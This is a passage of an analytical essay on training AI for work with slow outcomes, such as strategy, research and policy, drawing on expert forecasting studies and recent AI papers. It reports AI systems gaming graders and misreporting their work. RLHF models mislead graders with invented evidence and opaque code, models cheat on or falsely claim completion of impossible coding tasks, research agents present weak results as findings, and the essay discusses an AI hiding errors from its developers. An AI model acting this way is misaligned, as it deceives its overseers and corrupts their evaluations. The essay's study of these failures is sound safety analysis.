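Policy advisers face a similar problem with longer delays. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a test in which 284 specialists forecast political and economic events over roughly two decades. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

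This is discouraging for anyone who wants to train an AI on judgments of twenty-year policies, but judging a policy is different from forecasting events. An economist may not know whether a country will be in recession in five years but still know which of two tax changes would do more for employment. She only has to predict the difference in employment between the two, and much of what makes the future uncertain would affect employment equally under either.

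DellaVigna and Pope tested this second skill in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017). Nearly 10,000 people recruited online pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair. The researchers tried 18 treatments to motivate them, including payment by results and comparisons with other people. They gave 208 academic experts the results of three of the payment schemes and asked them to predict the average score for each of the other 15 treatments.

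The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, far higher than any correlation in the business records. It was also more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Professors who had more citations, held more senior posts or had worked on the topic were no more accurate than the rest.

The experts predicted the size of the scores more accurately than students and online workers did, but the students and online workers were just as good at ranking the treatments. For example, if three treatments lead to 1,500, 1,900 and 2,000 points and a forecaster predicts 1,000, 1,400 and 1,500, every prediction is 500 too low but the order is correct. Many of the online workers made mistakes like this, misjudging the general level of effort more than the differences between treatments.

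For training an AI, it is often enough for a judge to rank the options correctly. DeepSeek's method, for example, compared each attempt with the average for the same question, so a judge who scored every attempt 500 points too low would give the same training signal. The size of the difference matters when the options have different costs. If a reminder letter costs £1 and a home visit costs £50, a health service needs to know how much better the visit works before deciding whether to pay for it. A judge also needs to estimate sizes when considering a proposal that is unlikely to succeed, because she has to weigh its possible gain against its chance of success.

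The average person's ranking correlated with the true order at about 0.4, but a group's average forecast reached about 0.8. Averaging could not have helped the conference reviewers nearly as much. The gain suggests that most of the forecasters' mistakes were individual ones that cancelled out. Averaging just five experts' forecasts already gave a large improvement, so a developer would not need a panel of 200.

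Forecasters' past accuracy predicted their performance better than their credentials did. People whose forecast for one simple treatment was close to the actual result tended to forecast the others more accurately. DellaVigna and Pope used signs like this to select the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, who then beat the experts by 15 per cent on forecasts that weren't used to select them. Tetlock's later forecasting research found the same pattern. A developer could therefore choose judges by testing them on questions that can be answered quickly, provided that skill on those questions carries over to questions whose answers arrive slowly.

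The key-pressing experiment was an easy case. The treatments differed by only one paragraph of instructions, and the task lasted ten minutes. The forecasters also knew three of the results, which gave them a sense of how much money mattered, whereas someone judging a new twenty-year policy may have no results to start from.

In a larger experiment outside the laboratory, impartial judges failed to predict which exercise programmes would work best, although the results took only weeks to arrive. Scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and tested them on more than 60,000 people, according to Nature Asia. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The best one offered tiny rewards for returning after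 a missed workout.

The gym programmes were probably harder to rank because they were more alike. Scientists had designed all of them to encourage exercise, while the treatments in the key-pressing experiment offered people very different things. Once an AI has learned to write sensible policies, its judges will face a choice more like the one between gym programmes. For short programmes, a developer can test many ideas at once, as the gym study did. But this method relies on measured results, and only 8 per cent of the gym programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. A policymaker who wants long-term change may therefore learn little about it even from a fast test.

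### Hospitals that follow the right steps

Medicine has much better evidence about individual steps. For example, trials have shown that giving aspirin after a heart attack saves lives, so an inspector who approves of it relies on more than her own opinion. If sound steps reliably led to good results, hospitals that took the recommended steps more often should have clearly lower death rates.

Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction*, examined how often 962 American hospitals followed recommended steps for heart attack patients, such as giving aspirin and quickly restoring blood flow to the heart. Together, these measures explained only 6 per cent of the differences between hospitals' 30-day death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24.

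A step in medical care can save many lives and still explain very little of the difference in death rates between hospitals, if most hospitals already follow it. In an invented example, a drug cuts a patient's risk of dying from 20 to 15 per cent. Hospitals give it to an average of 90 per cent of patients, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and their death rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If an average hospital stopped using the drug, its death rate would rise by about 4.5 points, but a 4-point difference in use changes the death rate by only 0.2 points. Differences in use therefore explain (0.2 / 1.5)², or about 2 per cent, of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

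The recommended steps also cover only part of good care. A hospital's death rate depends on how quickly staff notice complications and how skilled its surgeons are, and a record that a patient received a drug does not measure either. Chance also affects death rates, especially in hospitals with few heart attack patients. The 6 per cent may overstate the effect of the steps, because hospitals that follow them carefully may be better run in other ways.

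A low correlation between judges' scores and results among polished plans doesn't show that earlier process supervision was wasted. Early in training, an AI may often recommend a launch without checking the size of the market. Process supervision can teach it to check almost every time. Once it does, that part of the score no longer separates good plans from bad ones, just as aspirin use no longer separates good hospitals from bad ones. The AI might still give worse advice without the check.

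The argument holds only for steps that help. Trials can establish which steps do, but strategy has far fewer trials than medicine, and a judge's approval is a weak substitute. The Nigerian competition included such a trial because its organisers awarded many of the grants by lot. The trial showed that the grants helped firms survive and grow, but the judges' scores did not predict which firms would do best. It may therefore be easier to learn whether an action works on average than to learn which of several good proposals will succeed.

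### The records compared

The table compares these records. The figures for the MIT mentors, the later Canadian ratings and the hospitals were converted from other published figures, and all the comparisons are rough because the outcomes differ.

| Study | Judge | Delay | Outcome | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian business plans (McKenzie and Sansone) | 20 business experts | 3 years | Survival, employment, sales and profits | None among non-winners; weak for employment among winners |
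| MIT ventures (Scott and colleagues) | Volunteer mentors | About 2 to 9 years | Regular sales | Correlation of 0.13, mostly from research-heavy industries |
| Canadian inventions, 1989–1993 (Åstebro and Koehler) | Trained analysts | About 1.5 years to market | Any sales | Correlation of 0.38 |
| Canadian inventions, 1994–2001 (Åstebro and Koehler) | Trained analysts | About 1.5 years to market | Any sales | Correlation of 0.15 |
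| Political forecasts (Tetlock) | 284 specialists | Up to several years | Political and economic events | Little better than chance |
| Key-pressing treatments (DellaVigna and Pope) | Average of 208 academics | None, as the experiment was complete | Points scored in ten minutes | Correlation of 0.77 |
| Gym programmes (*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*) | Impartial judges | 4 weeks | Weekly gym visits | Failed to predict the best programmes |
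| Heart attack care (Bradley and colleagues) | Record of recommended steps | 30 days | Deaths | Correlation of 0.24 |

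## When expert judgment can be trusted, and how well people grade AI reasoning

Academics could predict which treatments would make people press keys faster, but experienced business people in Nigeria could not predict which new firms would survive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a general explanation for differences like this. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was remarkably good. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but they agreed on when an expert deserves trust.

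### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern she has met before, and she recalls the answer from memory. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found that they were relying on a range of signs, some not yet described in the medical literature.

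This kind of recognition requires valid cues, meaning things an expert can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens later. It also requires long practice, with feedback fast and clear enough for the expert to learn the cues. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

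People can learn a skill even when luck affects the results, as poker players do when they learn to make good bets despite losing many of them. But practice doesn't help if there are no cues to learn. Kahneman and Klein think this is nearly true of long-range political forecasting. To illustrate the role of chance, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

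People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early twentieth century, one physician often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, and their illness seemed to confirm his hunches.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to her skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted performance, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, so a coherent five-year plan can inspire great confidence even when there is very little evidence for it.

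### What three judges have had the chance to learn

Most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting signs of fraud. The same is probably true of the people who would judge an AI's work in fields where outcomes arrive slowly.

A research adviser sees dozens of experiments fail for lack of a control group or enough participants, usually within months. She has far less opportunity to learn which research directions will matter in ten years. A strategist soon learns whether her cost estimates were right, but if she recommends entering a new market, the profits arrive five years later, after a recession and a change of chief executive have also affected them. A policy analyst learns quickly that a form confuses applicants, but may retire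 before anyone can measure how a pension reform affected saving. Even then, nobody can observe what people would have saved without the reform.

Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". If a strategist oversees two launches a year for 30 years, and each takes five years to resolve, she will see about 50 results before she retires. Chess masters practice for an estimated 10,000 hours, and they learn the result of every game when it ends.

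This is a serious problem for process supervision. Developers turn to judges when results arrive too slowly to train the AI, but the same delay may have kept the judges from learning good judgment. Still, the judges have had decades to learn, and they can ask why a launch failed.

Team B, the developer free to use any method, has to rely on the same judges wherever it has no results. But the worse the judges are, the more Team B gains from any archive of old results that only it can use as a reward.

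### Ways around the shortage of feedback

Judging small steps helps when the steps have faster feedback than the project. An expert who has checked hundreds of cost estimates against later invoices can judge an AI's estimates well, even if she has seen few complete strategies succeed or fail. But someone still has to decide how much each step matters and what the steps show together. Suppose five studies find that customers will pay £40 for a product, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If all five surveyed the same unrepresentative list of customers, the chance is close to 1 in 5. A judge who approves each study separately could miss that they used the same list.

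A developer could also recruit judges from fields where outcomes arrive sooner. Choosing people who forecast well on short questions worked in the key-pressing experiment, where the remaining questions were similar. Their skill may not carry over to less similar questions, because expertise can be fractionated, meaning that people are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. For example, financial analysts may be skilled at assessing whether a company will do well commercially without being good at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

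Perhaps the best reply is that a judge need not use intuition. In Ought's version of process supervision, she follows an argument and checks the evidence, as archaeologists do when they date stone tools. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply less directly to this kind of reasoning. However, people often skip the checking. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would show that it costs 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities get it wrong.

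A developer can require judges to do the arithmetic, but it is harder to make them think of a consideration that nobody has mentioned. Klein's "premortem" is one attempt, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Judges could do this before scoring an AI's proposal. It should bring out more objections, though they would still need judgment to decide which were serious.

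Statistical rules are another option. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Rules do well where cues are weak, largely because they use the cues consistently. But fitting a rule normally requires many similar cases, a reliable measure of success and conditions that don't change much, and fields where outcomes arrive slowly often lack all of these.

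Researchers can build a rule without any outcome data by fitting it to an expert's judgments. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to predict each clinician's judgments. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case.

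A reward model trained on a judge's scores resembles one of Goldberg's formulas, so it may evaluate ordinary proposals slightly better than the judge does, even if nobody ever learns how they turned out. It would also inherit any bias the judge applies consistently. But an AI in training changes its proposals to raise its score, whereas Goldberg's patients were not trying to get a particular diagnosis.

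### Graders before and after training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects human graders, using two language models that are small and old by today's standards.

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Graders had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and graders had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked, during which they could run their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers and paid graders more for correct verdicts.

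Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built from ratings of arguments on this task and once with one built from chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated the graders, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

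| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before training (%) | Wrong verdicts after (%) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of this task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training made graders more likely to approve the models' work, but barely made the work more correct. In one case graders ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the grader wrote. The question-answering model learned to make its arguments for wrong answers more consistent and to invent more convincing evidence for them.

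Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the work was actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled graders far less often. Outcome supervision therefore did better than approval on tasks with an answer key, even though the graders were not especially poor judges. Their verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth, higher than the judges of research, inventions or start-ups achieved.

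The question-answering results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 87 per cent of cases, and that it did not give the reward model the passage. When they reran the version based on general preferences with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human grading.

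The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real graders don't have time to check long documents.

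The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary training makes models mislead people about questions they could have answered. But the faulty setup resembles work with slow outcomes more closely than the corrected one does. When an AI proposes a five-year strategy, neither the AI nor its judge has the information needed to tell whether the strategy will succeed. If training can't make the proposals much more accurate, it can still make them more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues also ran the newer model without the missing information. Its accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas accuracy did fall in their reproduction of the original experiment.

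### Research papers that their graders knew well

Graders with more time and expertise can be much harder to impress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in credit to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help.

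Both sets of authors rejected the agents' papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was much the same.

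The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, which suggests that AI reviewers can help people find flaws in such work. The agents usually responded to the reviews by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Training an agent on these reviews might teach it to do better experiments or to write caveats that satisfy the reviewer.

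Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders partly because conference reviewers have only a few hours and no stake in the question. A company can also submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only the ones that get in. But the original authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The experiment covered only two papers, so it shows little about how often such graders make mistakes.

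The authors had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, so they could compare the AI's work with their own. The annotators in DeepMind's mathematics experiment could similarly compare it with reference solutions. A judge of twenty-year policies could also spend months on her own analysis, but she would have time to do this for very few of the proposals an AI produces in training.

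### Errors that collect where the judge is weakest

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider what happens when AI agents produce alignment research that people find hard to check. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. The paper's argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It is a prediction, and the paper does not test it with an experiment.

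Training on people's approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an AI's strategy memos contain 100 errors. Eighty are obvious, such as wrong sums, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them. The other 20 are subtle, such as unrepresentative surveys, and she catches 10 per cent of those, so she catches 74 errors in all. If training eliminates every error she catches, a new batch of memos will have 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, and she will catch only 9 of these 26, or about 35 per cent.

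The memos are much better than before, and fewer errors get past the reviewer, 17 instead of 26. But she now misses most of the errors that remain, so her approval of a memo is weaker evidence that it is sound than her old record suggests. The client is worse off than before only if something else also changes. For example, the AI might write twice as many memos, letting 34 errors through, or it might learn to choose surveys that favor its proposals and so make subtle errors more often than it did at first.

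Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect that people will struggle to grade AI work. An AI's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know where to look. Copies of one model share training and data, so ten papers they write in support of a claim may all be wrong for the same reason. Some correct solutions may rely on arguments that no person can follow. Reviewers may also have to hurry because AI produces so much work. But many errors in current systems are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29 per cent of the time.

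In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment, the first sign of an error could be a catastrophe. A company can usually survive one bad launch, but if each launch takes five years, an AI may repeat the mistake in many more plans before anyone discovers it.

### Why a judge's record with people can mislead

The same pressure affects predictive validity. A developer might measure how well a judge assesses plans that people wrote, and then assume she will judge an AI's plans equally well.

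Suppose her score for a plan is the sum of its soundness and its polish, and only soundness affects the result. Plans by different people vary a lot in soundness and less in polish. An AI writing many versions of one plan has the same knowledge each time, so its versions differ mainly in polish. The table gives invented figures for both sets of plans, assuming soundness and polish vary independently.

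| | Plans by people | Versions by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of soundness | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of polish | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation between score and soundness | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Extra soundness expected from 10 extra points | 8 | 1 |

The correlation is the standard deviation of soundness divided by the standard deviation of the total score. This is 2/√(2² + 1²), or 0.89, for people's plans and 1/√(1² + 3²), or 0.32, for the AI's versions. The last row uses variances (squared standard deviations). Soundness accounts for 4/5 of the variance in people's scores but only 1/10 of the variance in the AI's. A human plan that scores 10 points higher is therefore 8 points sounder on average.

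Training favours the versions with higher scores, so at first it improves whatever varies most among them. When the AI's average score has risen by 10 points, about 9 of them have come from polish. A developer who relied on the judge's record with people would expect eight times as much improvement as the AI has made. The judge is as perceptive as before and applies the same standard, but the AI's work varies in different ways from people's work.

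In this example, the plans still get slightly better. But if the AI can make them more polished by leaving out risks, they may get worse while their scores go up.

Developers can partly measure how well people grade AI reasoning without waiting for outcomes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI to hide errors in research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest testing non-experts on work that experts can check, to see which kinds of help improve the non-experts' verdicts. A developer could repeat these tests during training and stop training when the judges begin to miss too many errors. The tests would cover only flaws that somebody thought to plant or knew how to recognise.

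### Evaluating the work and evaluating its author

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because people can evaluate the process that produced an output as well as the output itself. To decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics, but she can also ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

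Carlsmith uses "process" to mean the author of a piece of work and how that author came to be, not the steps in the work. In his terms, a judge who scores each step of an AI's plan is still evaluating output. Evaluating the process would mean studying the AI itself: how it was trained, how it behaves on tasks people can check, and what researchers can learn about its internal workings.

The two kinds of evidence support each other. An employer may be able to catch a programmer's honest mistakes but not bugs he hid deliberately. If she has good reason to think he isn't hiding any, her checks may be enough. Similarly, a judge's approval of a strategy means more if the AI has shown no tendency to exploit her weaknesses.

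How much people need this extra evidence depends on the subject. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating science, where they can run experiments or check the mathematics. He thinks their record is much weaker in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where they have to decide by "just thinking about it". He puts some alignment research in this group. Much long-term strategy would belong there too, because the answer comes too late to inform the decision.

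He hopes AI can first take over the experimental part of alignment research, which people can evaluate fairly well. It could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest. Researchers might train an AI on easy physics problems, see whether it does well on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because they need it to automate valuable work such as business strategy and cancer research. But he warns that an AI that was deceiving its developers could distort the evidence about how it generalises.

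Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on easier tasks is enough to show that a skill carries over to tasks people can't evaluate, because nobody can confirm this directly. In slow fields, though, outcomes do eventually arrive, and past ones are already available. Carlsmith suggests training a separate AI only on text from before a certain date and asking it to forecast what happened next. A developer could extend this to strategy by having such an AI assess plans from 2015, then comparing its assessments with how the plans had turned out by 2020.

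This would take months instead of five years, though training the extra model would be expensive. A developer committed to process supervision could do it without using any result as a reward. But if she trained many versions and kept whichever did best on the old plans, she would be selecting for outcomes.

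## How AI is now trained for work whose results come late

Developers already train models to plan research and forecast events, although nobody can check such work immediately. Some rely on a judge, usually another AI with a written list of criteria. Others use past cases whose results are now known.

### Marking research plans against a list

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model to plan research using rubric grades. Carrying out the plans would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained the model only on the grades.

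1. An AI reads a published paper and writes down a goal its authors faced, 15 things a good plan must include, and a reference solution.
2. A second AI cuts the list to the ten best items.
3. The model in training sees only the goal. It can think for as long as it likes, but its plan must not exceed 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of the untrained model marks the plan, with the list and the reference solution in front of it. For each item, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting money.
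5. An item counts only if that part of the plan breaks none of the guidelines. The reward is the share of items that count, minus a penalty if the plan is too long.
6. The model writes eight plans for each goal, and training makes the better ones more likely.

One goal was to design a system that rewrites the instructions for software tools so that language models can use them. The ten-item list used to score plans required the system to be fully automatic, as stated in the goal. It also required the system to try out a wide range of uses, which was not in the goal. A plan that satisfied seven of the ten items would score 0.7.

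Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from before and after training, for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair.

| What the experts compared | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
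| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The trained model's plans were more thorough but also more complicated. The experts expected these plans to produce better research. But reviewers had also expected good results from the AI-generated ideas that Si and colleagues later tested, and many of those disappointed.

The frozen grader's marks kept rising throughout training. After about 120 rounds, however, a stronger AI grader's marks no longer showed the same improvement, and the plans began to fill with unnecessary details. Goel and colleagues therefore kept the model from round 100. They could detect the problem because they had the stronger grader. They point out that a company training the most capable model available would need human experts for this check.

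The lists also contain some hindsight, because an AI wrote them from the finished paper, which used an approach that had worked well enough to publish. That hindsight helps a weak grader, much as reference solutions helped DeepMind's annotators, but a plan that reaches the goal by another route may lose marks. For example, one item on the software list requires a trial-and-error method that isn't mentioned in the goal. Still, combining the specific lists with the general guidelines helped in tests on a smaller model. Plans satisfied 29.7 per cent of the items after training with both, and about 20 per cent after training with either alone.

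In rubric grading, the grader scores the plan before anyone runs the experiment. This makes it process supervision with respect to real-world results, although researchers often call a single score for a finished answer an outcome reward. Team A can therefore use rubric grading as freely as Team B.

A model can also raise its score through writing style. *TIGER* (2026) describes a way to reduce this when training a model to propose ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. Another AI first rewrites each idea in neutral language, keeping the scientific content, and the reward model scores the rewritten version, so persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the score. A persuasive false claim would probably survive the rewrite, though, because it is part of the content.

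### Learning from events that have since happened

A developer can train a forecaster on real outcomes by choosing an event whose result is already known, showing the model only what people could have read beforehand, and scoring its forecast against what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) was an early example of this approach and tested it on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents the same approach as an extension of training on checkable answers.

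Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched a dated news archive and gave probabilities on about four dates before each event, so each result could be used to score several forecasts. Training lowered its average Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). The answer it rated most likely was right 50.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.6. Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model.

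Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The model mainly learned to weigh evidence better. Given the same articles, it beat its untrained version by about 0.06, while the articles it found improved other models' forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016.

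A thousand results can therefore teach a useful skill. But Ye and colleagues compared their model with its untrained version and other forecasting systems, not with the same model trained on judgments of its forecasts. The market traders' prices give some idea of what judgments could have taught it, and they were more accurate than the trained model. On a typical question, measured by the geometric mean, the probability the model assigned to the right answer was about two-thirds of the traders' probability, up from about half before training. Traders set their prices before the event, so Team A could have used them as a training signal.

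Luck also complicates training on outcomes. DeepSeek's method usually divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the model's forecasts cluster around 80 per cent. Small differences between the forecasts change their Brier scores about four times as much if the event fails to happen. Dividing by the spread therefore gives the failures only a quarter of their proper weight. The training now favours a forecast of

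0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4) = 0.94.

Ye and colleagues left out this division. When they put it back, the forecasts became overconfident, although the answers rated most likely were right about as often as before.

The model could not have memorised the results, because every training event took place after its release. To rule out memorisation for five-year product launches, a developer would need a model whose training text ended before those launches began. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead uses events that have not happened yet. It stores each forecast, waits for the event, then fills in the reward and updates the model. With a five-year wait, the developer would probably have replaced the model long before its rewards arrived.

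### Learning from citations

Published papers provide a record of slower outcomes, such as citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They then used one of these models as a judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

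Tong and colleagues also trained the same idea-writing model using the small judge as it was before it learned from citations. This comes close to measuring how much less competitive process supervision makes a model. Three AI judges compared each trained model's ideas with the original model's, and the majority decided.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Wins, papers from the training period | Wins, later papers |
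|---|---|---|
| Before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| After citation training | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Judgment alone produced between three-fifths and three-quarters of the lead over an even contest, and citation data produced the rest. But Team A could choose a better judge, so the result may overstate what the team would lose. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model that Tong and colleagues did not train, predicted citations correctly for 81.6 per cent of pairs. The small judge scored 58.1 per cent before citation training and 77.3 per cent after. A prediction counted only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-5.4's training data may have included text about some of the papers, and nobody tested the model as the source of the reward.

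The gain is also uncertain because the final comparison was itself a prediction of which ideas were better, and nobody carried them out to check. If the three AI judges and the citation-trained judge all favor fashionable topics, training could raise the score without improving the research.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used 100,000 computer science papers, half to train a judge and half to train and test a model that writes ideas. The judge predicted each paper's citations per year on a five-level scale. It was right 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with the true levels.

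This looks far better than the NeurIPS reviewers' record, but the sample makes prediction easier. Kale and colleagues chose about as many highly cited papers as ordinary ones, which raises the correlation, the opposite of what range restriction does. If their selection doubled the usual spread of outcomes, a correlation of 0.5 would become 0.76 under the formula for range restriction. Tong and colleagues also made prediction easier by using pairs with clearly different citation counts. Reviewers choosing among respectable papers have a harder task, and so would a judge of an AI's polished proposals.

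Training with this judge raised the share of ideas that a majority of AI evaluators considered impactful from 30.66 to 51.66 per cent. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8 per cent of the trained model's ideas, but GPT-5.1 approved only 19.9 per cent. After training, the ideas were more detailed and technical. One proposal, for detecting faked faces, claimed state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, as if someone had already run the experiments. An evaluator that rewards such claims is assuming that an untested method will work.

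### Research with a score to climb

AI agents can make much more progress in research when each attempt is scored within the hour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score from three to five benchmarks. A shared leaderboard let them build on one another's results.

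The score was the geometric mean of a method's improvements, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were ineligible. For all ten behaviours, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Using several benchmarks mattered, because methods that agents tuned on only one did not carry over to others.

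For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose their own methods. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

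The agents used these scores to decide what to try next, rather than for further training, and abandoned methods that scored badly. This is another advantage of fast results. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents built on the same model but without such a score, and those agents presented weak results as findings, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when a problem appears only after an AI agent has worked for days, because each trial will take longer. They worry that safety research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Stuhlmüller and Byun had earlier worried about a similar imbalance between persuasion and policy analysis.

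### Whether skill carries over from fast work

Training a model on quickly checked tasks might make it better at slow work, even if it never trains on slow results. The strongest evidence comes from general-purpose models that researchers included only for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 on the forecasting test, about the same as the model that Ye and colleagues had trained on resolved events. GPT-5.4 nearly matched the best citation-trained judge, which was right on 82.7 per cent of pairs. Neither needed the researchers' training to reach that level. But both have learned from enormous amounts of text, and their developers may have trained them on forecasting or on people's judgments, so the results don't show how much of their skill came from training on programs and mathematics.

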